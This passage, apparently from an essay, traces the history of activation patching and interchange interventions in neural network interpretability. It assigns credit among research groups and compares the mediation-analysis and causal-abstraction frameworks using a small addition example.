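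The *pyvene* paper (2024), which presents a library for intervening on neural networks, gives the broadest credit. It says interchange interventions are "also known as activation patching" and cites Geiger (2020), Vig (2020) and Wang (2023). Geiger is also one of the library's developers. In the paper's example, the base prompt is "The capital of Spain is" and the source prompt is "The capital of Italy is". The code copies three numbers from one feed-forward network in the source run into the base run. It requires no hypothesised algorithm, so the same code can be used for either patching or an interchange test.

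Even papers that credit Geiger cite different work. *pyvene* cites a 2020 paper, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* cites one from 2022, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites one from 2024. The later dates probably refer to the published versions of papers that extended the method. Taking them as dates of invention would place the technique two to four years too late, and the 2024 date would place it after causal tracing.

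### Who has the best claim to each part

Among the studies discussed here, Besserve and colleagues have the earliest claim to copying an activation from one run into another, subject to the uncertainty about their first version. Vig's and Geiger's groups share the credit for doing this in language models, since Vig's paper came out only a few days before Geiger's. Researchers in other areas may have done the same thing even earlier without naming it.

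Robins and Greenland, along with Pearl, have the best claim to the theory of direct and indirect effects. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl have the best claim to extending it to particular paths. Vig and colleagues deserve credit for recognising that researchers can measure natural effects directly in a neural network. The theory of causal abstraction has a separate origin. Beckers and Halpern defined constructive abstraction in 2019, and Geiger and colleagues connected it to interchange interventions in neural networks in 2021.

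Geiger's group also has the best claim to introducing the test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Soulos and colleagues had earlier compared a network's exact output with a symbolic prediction, but they did not copy activations from a second input or search the network for an algorithm's variables. Vig and colleagues did copy activations, but they measured the size of the effect without predicting a particular output.

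Later researchers did the most to spread the technique. Meng and colleagues applied it to factual knowledge, which interested many more people than the grammar of negation. Wang and colleagues used it to describe a whole circuit, and Nanda's library and tutorials made it easy to try. This work helps explain why newcomers often learned the technique as causal tracing or activation patching and only later found the 2020 papers.

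Vig's study influenced causal tracing. Meng and colleagues cite the study and adopt its effects in modified form, and Yonatan Belinkov is an author of both papers. Wang and colleagues state that path patching generalises Vig's method. The connection to image generators is looser. David Bau, whose interventions on such networks Besserve and colleagues discuss, later helped develop causal tracing, but this is no evidence that hybridization served as a model. The 2019 and April 2020 papers establish only that constituent surgery and the first interchange experiments resemble each other.

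### Mediation or abstraction as the common framework

Two later surveys organise the same methods around different ideas. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026), Aaron Mueller and colleagues start from mediation analysis and classify studies by the kind of mediator, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction, and by how researchers search for the mediators that matter. Geiger and colleagues start from causal abstraction in their 2025 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

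The earlier addition example shows what each framework emphasises. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input, copying the sum of the first two digits changes the output from 6 to 12. The source's own output is 15, so the effects, measured as differences, are

TE = 15 − 6 = 9

NIE = 12 − 6 = 6

NDE = (3 + 6) − 6 = 3.

In mediation analysis, the result is that two-thirds of the total effect passes through this location, while in causal abstraction, it is that the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts.

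Mediation analysis and interchange interventions give matching descriptions of a network when copying a mediator always gives the source's output, whatever the base input. In that case, the mediator carries the entire effect, and the network passes every swap test for a simple algorithm that computes the mediator from the input and the output from the mediator alone. Most components carry only part of an effect, so researchers must choose between measuring that part and writing down a fuller algorithm that explains it.

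Researchers who worked on these methods helped write both surveys. Belinkov helped write the 2020 mediation study and the 2022 study of causal tracing, and he and Bau are both authors of the survey built around mediators. Geiger, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard helped develop interchange interventions and causal abstraction before writing the article that places abstraction at the centre. Their involvement does not make either framework wrong, but a reader who relies on only one survey will see the other group's central idea presented as a special case.

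Differences between research communities also affect who gets credit. In *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish several meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", including a narrow technical one (understanding neural networks through their causal mechanisms) and a narrow cultural one (work by a particular community that grew up largely separately from earlier interpretability research in NLP). Vig's and Geiger's 2020 papers fit the technical definition well but came out of NLP research. A history of the community could therefore reasonably begin its account of activation patching with causal tracing in 2022, but a history of the method has to begin in 2020 or earlier.
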